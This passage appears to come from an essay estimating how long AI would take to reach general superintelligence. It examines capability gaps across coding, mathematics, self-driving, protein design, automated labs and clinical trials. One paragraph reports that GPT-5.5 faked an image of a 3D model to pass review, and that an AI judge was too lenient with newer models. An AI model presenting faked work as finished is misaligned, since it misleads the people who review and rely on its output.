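| Claude Fable 5 | 90% of runs on Rails coding tasks | 15.8% of freelance projects |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% of runs on Rails coding tasks | 65% of requirements at Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier | 65% of requirements at Epoch AI |

A score of 65% could be close to or far from the threshold for useful work, depending on how hard the remaining requirements are to meet. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A job may therefore show little sign of automation until AI meets the last few requirements, then change quickly.

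It is also becoming harder to grade this work automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models' work. The judge was far too lenient with newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, but a company that used it to train a model would often be rewarding work that people would reject.

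### Strengths and weaknesses within AI research

Models also do some AI research tasks well and others badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users.

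The low score for this code is surprising, since a company can check whether the code works and how fast it runs. The score may be low because the code depends on specialised hardware and a large system that outsiders never see, so models have less of it to learn from. If so, easy checking isn't enough to make a model good at a task, and a field can lag even when it is part of the company's own work.

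The figures come from tasks that researchers chose to hand over. As agents improve, people presumably give them harder work, which would hold the success rate down. Success rates could also differ between kinds of task because people delegate more ambitious work in some than in others. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, so they evidently find the agents useful despite the failures.

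METR (2026) found a similar weakness on a problem with a clear score, a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary runs, it spent more than $10,000 on agents but estimated an "expenditure horizon" of only $0 to $3,000. This measure compares spending on agents with spending on people. People had already found the easy improvements, so the agents had to find new ideas when few were left.

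By September 2026, OpenAI's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI said that people still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Current models are therefore well short of a superintelligent AI researcher. Such a researcher might not share their weakness at other work, which may come in large part from the same lack of judgement that limits them in AI research.

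### The mathematical results of 2026

AI improved much faster at mathematics than at freelance work. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about distances between points. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for a certain logic problem needs exponential time. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

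AI didn't do this mainly by searching for counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. So work that is easy to check can still require original ideas.

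But mathematicians had already decided that these problems were worth solving, and in many cases had spent decades explaining why. Solving a famous conjecture therefore doesn't test whether an AI can find an important question or persuade anyone to care about the answer, which are large parts of research taste.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, to set the pace of its effects. When METR published its November results, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

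The mathematical results support the idea of a wide gap, but they can't show how fast it is growing, because nobody has a comparable list of the 100 most important open problems in management and when each was solved. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so if the gap is growing, other work is still improving, but more slowly than work that is easy to check.

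### Whether one factor explains most abilities

Some evidence suggests that abilities improve together. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed models' scores on many benchmarks and found that one general factor accounted for much of the variation. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. The next factor mainly distinguished Anthropic's models, which were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at maths and vision.

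The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, relies on this pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. Epoch AI has found that the best overall score rises by about 14 points a year, so Astra's six-point gap between maths and software engineering equals about five months of progress. By this measure, the leading models are fairly well-rounded.

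That result favours a short delay, but most benchmarks in such indexes have answers that a computer can check. An index with few other tasks can't reveal whether AI performs worse on them.

A general factor would also appear without any transfer between subjects. Suppose a company trained its model separately on ten subjects and made it a little better at each of them every year. Newer models would beat older ones at all ten, and one factor would explain nearly all the differences between models, even if training on coding did nothing for law.

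We could use the factor as evidence about the last step only if we knew that it included fields in which companies have done no special training. Burnham's result doesn't separate those fields from the rest. The result is better evidence that companies can improve many abilities at once than that AI research produces the other abilities.

Coding isn't every recent model's strongest field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect frontier AI to be most valuable, and left out others such as government and real estate. Companies probably choose their training data similarly. AI may therefore lag longest in fields that nobody finds profitable enough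 to train it on, but AI 2027's "every cognitive task" includes those fields too.

### What slowed self-driving cars

Driving has the longest record of any AI skill that required practice in the real world. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020. DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, mastered chess in hours. In a case study described in Transformer, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety and other practical limits on how quickly a car can learn from each round of driving.

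METR's 2025 comparison also found slow progress in driving. The time Tesla's software could drive before a person had to intervene was doubling only about every 20 months. If that rate held while the equivalent measure for software work doubled every four months, driving would fall further behind each year.

According to Transformer, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. But teenagers have already spent years learning how people and objects move, and new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. Even so, with a learning algorithm that efficient, Waymo could probably have taught a car ordinary driving much sooner.

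Better learning might also have helped with rare events. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath. A person doesn't need practice in this situation to know that the car should stay still, and neither would an AI with the same general understanding.

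But the company would still have had to find out whether its car was safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving this takes in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same death rate *r*, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be:

*e*^(−*rn*)

This chance falls to 5% after about 275 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

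Greater sample efficiency would let the driver learn from fewer miles, but people would still need just as many miles of evidence that it was safe. A larger fleet of ten thousand cars could cover the distance in about 46 days, but only if regulators allowed that many unproven cars on the road. The company could also get evidence sooner by studying minor crashes, which are more common than deaths. To show that its cars had a tenth of the human death rate, which is closer to what superintelligence would mean, the company would need ten times as many miles without a death.

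Better sample efficiency would probably have removed much of the delay in learning to drive, but less of the delay before the public could use the cars. An AI might be an excellent driver for years before anyone could show that it was. By AI 2027's definition it would already have the skill, so some of the history of self-driving is about deployment rather than the last step to general superintelligence. The rest is about improvement, because a company that can't tell whether a new version is safer than the old one doesn't know which to keep.

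Most office work is less dangerous than driving. A company can test an AI that writes marketing copy on thousands of customers within a day, and a bad advertisement rarely injures anyone. Surgery, military command and running a power grid are more like driving, because failures are rare, serious and hard to learn from by trial and error.

### A fixed delay or a widening gap

Other work could be trailing coding by a roughly constant lag, and progress in computer use fits this account. In 2025, models failed most of OSWorld's two-minute tasks. By September 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version on which it took about 40 minutes per task. Freelance work also looks like it is beginning to catch up, with scores on freelance projects rising from 2.5% to 15.8%.

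Alternatively, the gap may be growing because companies can train AI much more effectively in fields where work is easy to check. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on several measures when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautioned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. If software horizons double every 3.6 months but horizons in another field double every seven, that field falls about 11 months further behind each year.

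The evidence leans towards a lag of one to three years for digital work that people can specify clearly and judge fairly quickly. For work that depends on long-term judgement, nobody has measured the lag well enough to tell whether it is growing.

Neither account is enough to predict how long the last step would take, because a delay measured today could shrink when AI research speeds up. Suppose computer use is two years behind coding entirely because of research the company hasn't done yet. With a progress multiplier of 250, the company could do that research in less than a week, even if better software also had to replace the gains that now come from more computing power. Time spent waiting for contractors or clients would shrink much less.

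To tell a fixed delay from a widening gap, researchers would need to give each new model the same set of tasks from many fields, with people judging the open-ended ones. They could then record when AI reached a given standard in coding and how much later it reached the equivalent standard in, say, architecture. The set would need to include some tasks too hard for any current model. Otherwise the gap might seem to close only because the coding scores had reached 100%.

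The researchers would also need to know what the companies had trained their models to do. If models got better at architecture only after a company bought thousands of architects' drawings, that would be little evidence of transfer. Researchers could test transfer much better if every company agreed to leave the same few professions out of its special training, but companies have an obvious commercial reason not to agree.

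A change in the speed of AI research might be the most useful evidence. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If other fields lag mostly because AI research takes time, Anthropic's models should now catch up there in about half the time. If they take as long as before, the delay probably comes from something that faster research doesn't supply.

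## Laboratory and engineering results that depend on physical experiments

Faster AI research doesn't supply the results of physical experiments. A company can run a million copies of an AI biologist, but bacteria will still grow at the same speed. If superintelligence in science and engineering requires a long series of such experiments, the last step can't be completed in two months unless the AI can do without most of them.

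### Five limits on what intelligence can do

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Amodei, a former biology and neuroscience researcher, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can control laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run.

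Amodei lists five things that would still limit a very powerful AI. Work in the physical world takes time, since cells need days or weeks to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. People also impose limits through laws, habits and the approval process for drugs. The last limit is physical law, such as the speed of light.

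Amodei considers only physical laws absolute, and thinks intelligence can eventually get around most of these limits. For example, an AI might develop a test on cells in a dish that replaces a test on live animals.

He guesses that such AI would produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace. He thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes.

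The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks, because biologists spent part of those 25 years running experiments to learn what CRISPR does in bacteria. A cleverer researcher might have thought of those experiments sooner, but someone would still have had to run them.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years happening in one. The average rates are similar, so his doubt must be about how soon the first results can arrive. Suppose a discovery requires eight experiments in a row, and each takes three months. More AI scientists would produce more such discoveries by working on them in parallel, but each would still take two years.

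Ten times the usual pace is slow compared with AI research in AI 2027, which goes 2,000 times faster than human research by the time general superintelligence arrives. Amodei's AI may be weaker than the superintelligence in AI 2027. But his 5 to 10 years begin once the AI exists, so he is forecasting what would happen after the last step, which doesn't contradict that step being short.

### Testing fewer designs

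AI has already reduced the number of experiments in protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Designers often want a protein that binds to a target, such as a molecule involved in a disease, and they can only be sure it does by making and testing it.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to bind five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acids for each shape and selected the candidates for testing, and OpenAI worked with the protein company Onava on the laboratory tests. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success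 for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate.

The success rate was much higher when the models started from proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions bound their targets (70%). Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibody drugs, 179 still bound their targets (66%). Redesigning a working protein is easier because it already has a suitable shape.

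OpenAI's result is some evidence of transfer, since a general-purpose model did work that usually requires one trained on proteins. A newer internal model scored 43.7%, against RFdiffusion's 27.8%, on a computer test of designing proteins around a required structural feature. But those designs still need laboratory tests, and the first experiment couldn't have worked as it did without specialised models.

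An AI can also use the specialised models as tools. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) asked two of Anthropic's models to do this. He gave them a 16,000-word protocol for running a design project, along with 24 to 48 hours and up to $10,000 of computing for a single target. The models researched each target, chose where to bind it, installed open-source protein software and delivered 30 ranked designs. Two outside laboratories then made and tested them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, as did 49% of those Claude had ranked first.

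Of Claude's 90 designs for one target, a protein called RBX1, 28 bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. Claude's best design bound more than 11 times as tightly as the competition's winning entry when a laboratory measured both together. Claude could read results from earlier design competitions, so it may have had more information than the entrants did.

According to Shanehsazzadeh, early projects screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find ones that bound, while recent methods need only tens or hundreds. At a success rate of 27%, ten designs would have about a 96% chance of including at least one that binds, if every target were equally difficult. (They weren't, and none of the designs for one of the 15 targets bound at all.)

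This saves a lot of material but not necessarily much time. A laboratory can test thousands of designs in parallel, so testing 30 might take almost as long. Better design saves more time when it makes a round of testing unnecessary. Claude received no laboratory results while designing, yet had working binders for 14 targets after one round. If an earlier method needed three rounds, Claude's designs would have cut the laboratory time to about a third.

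Some problems appear only in the laboratory. Shanehsazzadeh had chosen a sixteenth target, the mature form of a protein called GDF-8, but the protein clumped together under the test conditions. Neither laboratory got a usable measurement for any of the 120 designs for it.

Binding is also only an early step in making a drug, because a protein that binds its target may still be toxic or have no effect on the disease. Under Shanehsazzadeh's protocol, the designs were also meant to bind the mouse version of the target, and 130 of the 233 binders tested for this did. Researchers could then test the same protein in mice instead of designing a second one, but they would still have to wait for the results.

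### Experiments that people have already done

Claude needed so few tests partly because other people had already run many experiments. Anthropic used 3,532 earlier designs with known results to check the software that ranked Claude's designs. Without those results, someone would have had to run experiments to find out which predictions to trust.

Hurricane forecasting has a much longer record. Google DeepMind trained the 2025 version of its hurricane model on a reconstruction of past global weather and on data from nearly 5,000 cyclones over 45 years. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The atmosphere is one of the chaotic systems that Amodei had in mind, so a field can be limited by chaos and still have plenty of room for improvement. But satellites, aircraft and weather stations took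 decades to collect those observations, and no AI could have collected them during a two-month last step.

Biologists often have large datasets that leave out what they most need to know. Amodei used to collect data on the proteins in cells, and he complains that such data is noisy and misses a lot, such as which type of cell a protein came from. A better learning algorithm might infer some of this from other studies, but it couldn't infer the type of cell if nobody had recorded anything that depends on it.

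Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) makes a similar objection to a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AI to outperform people at nearly everything by 2027. The data that AI lacks includes the unwritten knowledge that Reed worries about and properties of physical objects that video doesn't reveal. But the article also predicts that AI will find many overlooked discoveries in the scientific literature, which is too large for anyone to read. For example, an AI might notice, without doing any experiments, that a drug that failed against one disease could work against another. Doctors would still have to try the drug on patients.

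### An automated laboratory

An AI needs access to a laboratory to get results that nobody has recorded. OpenAI connected GPT-5, its leading model of 2025, to a laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots carry out experiments and send back the data. OpenAI wanted to make protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses material extracted from cells. This method already gets around one of Amodei's limits, because nobody has to wait for living cells to grow while they make the protein.

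In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5 designed a set of recipes, robots mixed them and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next set. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes over six rounds. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds to reach a record low cost. The paper reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best method and a 27% higher yield per litre.

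The project took six months and cut the cost of a standard test protein to $422 per gram, according to R&D World, a trade publication. The previous cost must therefore have been about $700. If the improvement had been spread evenly, each round would have taken about a month and cut the cost by about 8%, but the real gains were probably less even.

A cell-free reaction usually takes hours, so the robots must have been idle for much of each month, waiting for things such as new supplies or instructions. A better-organised laboratory might finish a round in a few days. A more capable AI might also have needed fewer than six rounds, but it would still have had to test some unfamiliar recipes to learn which ones worked.

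Ginkgo's chief, Jason Kelly, credits the result to experiments that ran around the clock and shared data across a hundred hypotheses at once, not to superior intelligence. He made this argument in *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Ginkgo sells laboratory automation, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise this. But if he is right, a superintelligence would speed up this kind of research more by getting people to build more laboratories than by thinking better.

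The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the study's limitations significant. One limitation is that a recipe that makes one test protein cheaply may not work as well for another, and finding out would take more rounds of experiments.

### Waits that better design can't remove

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to testing drugs that barely work, and the statistics support him. Suppose half the patients with some disease survive for five years, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement. They need about 1,560 patients in each group if a drug raises survival to 55%, but only about 20 if it raises survival to 90%.

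An AI that designed much better drugs could therefore save researchers from recruiting thousands of patients. But both trials measure survival after five years, so both take at least that long. Researchers can get an answer sooner only if they measure an earlier outcome, such as whether a tumour shrinks.

Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects AI could get a very effective drug through the whole process in about a year, with a few attempts before one succeeds. The Covid vaccines were an unusually favourable case, however, because so many people were catching Covid that the difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups appeared within months.

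Experiments on ageing are at the other extreme. In an example from Transformer, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Amodei notes that some existing drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. But even a rat experiment takes several years, and people may not respond as rats do.

He suggests that researchers' most important need may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement of how fast a person's body is ageing. With one, they could tell within months whether a drug was having an effect. An AI could avoid much of the wait by looking for a biomarker in blood samples stored decades ago from people whose later health is known. But a drug might improve the biomarker without slowing ageing, just as training can raise a model's test score without making its code more acceptable to maintainers. To rule this out, researchers would have to see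 whether people who took the drug lived longer.

The table compares these waits with AI 2027's median of 58 days for the last step. Amodei gives ranges for cells and animals, and the table uses one week for cells and three months for animals. The time for testing a change to a small AI model is a guess.

| Experiment | Time for one round | Complete rounds in 58 days |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a change to a small AI model | 10 minutes | About 8,000 |
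| Growing cells | 1 week | 8 |
| GPT-5's protein recipes | 1 month | 1 |
| Testing a drug in animals | 3 months | 0 |
| Measuring five-year survival | 5 years | 0 |
| Measuring the effect of an ageing drug on lifespan | Up to 60 years | 0 |

An AI with enough laboratories could run thousands of different cell experiments in each of the eight weeks, which may be enough to learn a lot of cell biology. But an AI that has to learn from animal experiments wouldn't get any results before the last step was supposed to end.

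### Estimating the work behind a technology

Few forecasters have worked out how many rounds of experiments a particular invention would need. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become, but not about how difficult specific technologies are to develop. It criticizes, among others, Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after they began inventing.

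Epoch AI proposes that forecasters start by precisely defining one technology. They would then state assumptions about AI, such as the number of AI workers, how fast those workers think and what robots they control, and estimate how long the workers would take or what resources they would need. Repeating the estimate with different assumptions would show which matter most.

Suppose that a million AIs, each as good as the best human biologists, use existing laboratories to develop a drug that adds five years to the life of a healthy 60-year-old. If they need four week-long rounds of cell experiments, two three-month rounds in animals and a one-year human trial, the drug takes about 19 months, even if they do all their thinking instantly. But the one-year trial is possible only with a trustworthy biomarker. Without one, the estimate rises to decades, and more copies or faster thinking wouldn't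 change it. These numbers are only illustrative, but a forecaster should probably spend more time on the biomarker than on the speed of the AIs.

Damon Binder's work on energy is the only public example Epoch AI could think of that combines engineering with assumptions about AI. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that it could double in size within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, one megawatt would grow to about a million megawatts after 20 doublings, or about a year and a half. That is somewhat less than the capacity of all the power stations in the United States.

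Binder's result suggests that physical growth doesn't have to be slow, but it assumes an economy that already has plenty of robots. The fast doubling would start only after those robots had been developed and built.

Epoch AI expects some people to object that the future is too uncertain for this kind of calculation, and it answers with examples from spaceflight. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain by burning its fuel:

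gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

He calculated that liquid fuels would produce exhaust fast enough for a rocket to escape the Earth's gravity, and that gunpowder wouldn't. He was right, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples and that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than saying exactly when it will exist. The second point is true, but the last step of its proposal is to estimate how long the AI would take, which depends partly on how many tests will fail. For example, engineers could not have calculated from Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation how many engines would explode.

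Another objection is that people can't predict what a superintelligence would think of. Epoch AI replies that forecasters can start by considering what a weaker AI could do. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines made with atomic precision, within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. This reasoning can only set an upper limit on the time. Even if the weaker AIs would need 50 years, a superintelligence might find a method that requires far fewer experiments. To set a lower limit, a forecaster would have to identify a delay that no method could avoid.

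### Robots and factories after superintelligence

Forecasters who expect a rapid takeoff can accept most of this, because they expect the robots and factories to come after superintelligence, as in AI 2027. Transformer found that both sides of the dispute about data mostly agree that the time needed for serial experiments would delay changes in the wider world, even with fully general AI.

AI 2027's definition of superintelligence only compares the AI with the best human professional, and no human knows which drugs will extend life 60 years from now. An AI could therefore be far better than any human at designing such drugs while it waited for the same trial as everyone else. This is a good reason to reject the claim that AI can't be superintelligent until it has cured cancer or built a factory.

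It also answers part of Nautilus' criticism. Aschenbrenner predicted that robot factories would build more robot factories until they covered the Nevada desert. The article asks what the robots would build them from, and argues that nobody can rapidly make more of one advanced product without also making more of all its components. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million on a plan for its next collider. A superintelligence could presumably plan much faster, but it would still need mines and steel. This is a reason to expect a slow industrial explosion, but an AI in a data centre could be superintelligent before any of that expansion happened.

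But Aschenbrenner also wanted robots to collect the real-world data that AI lacked. If AI needs that data to become superintelligent, the robots can't come afterwards. The reply works only if the AI can learn everything it needs from simulation and from existing records and laboratories.

The target protein GDF-8 clumped together in Shanehsazzadeh's tests. Suppose an experienced chemist can usually tell which proteins will do this, but can't explain how. An AI that can't match her isn't yet generally superintelligent by AI 2027's definition. If it needs a year of laboratory work to catch up, general superintelligence arrives a year later. A forecaster could keep the earlier date by redefining general superintelligence so that such knowledge belongs to the industrial stage.

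One way to tell these cases apart is to ask the AI and the best human expert the same question without letting either run a new experiment. If the expert does better, the AI still has something to learn. If neither can answer, the missing experiment delays the discovery but isn't a weakness in the AI.

The AI Futures Model's definition is easier to meet. Its three-month preparation period would allow about a dozen week-long rounds of thousands of cell experiments each, and perhaps one round in animals. An AI could learn a lot of practical chemistry this way, but it would get very little practice at judging which drugs help patients over several years. It might still surpass human experts at this by studying old trials, as DeepMind's model did by studying old storms.

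Forecasters who place physical experiments after superintelligence still have to allow time for them. An AI that became superintelligent in December 2027 might design an excellent cancer drug that month, but it couldn't know by January how many patients the drug would cure. Amodei allows 5 to 10 years for at most a century's worth of progress in biology, and he doubts anyone could do it in one year. Cotra's forecast of a year or two for near-light-speed spacecraft is much harder to defend, unless the AIs can design a working spacecraft with very few tests.
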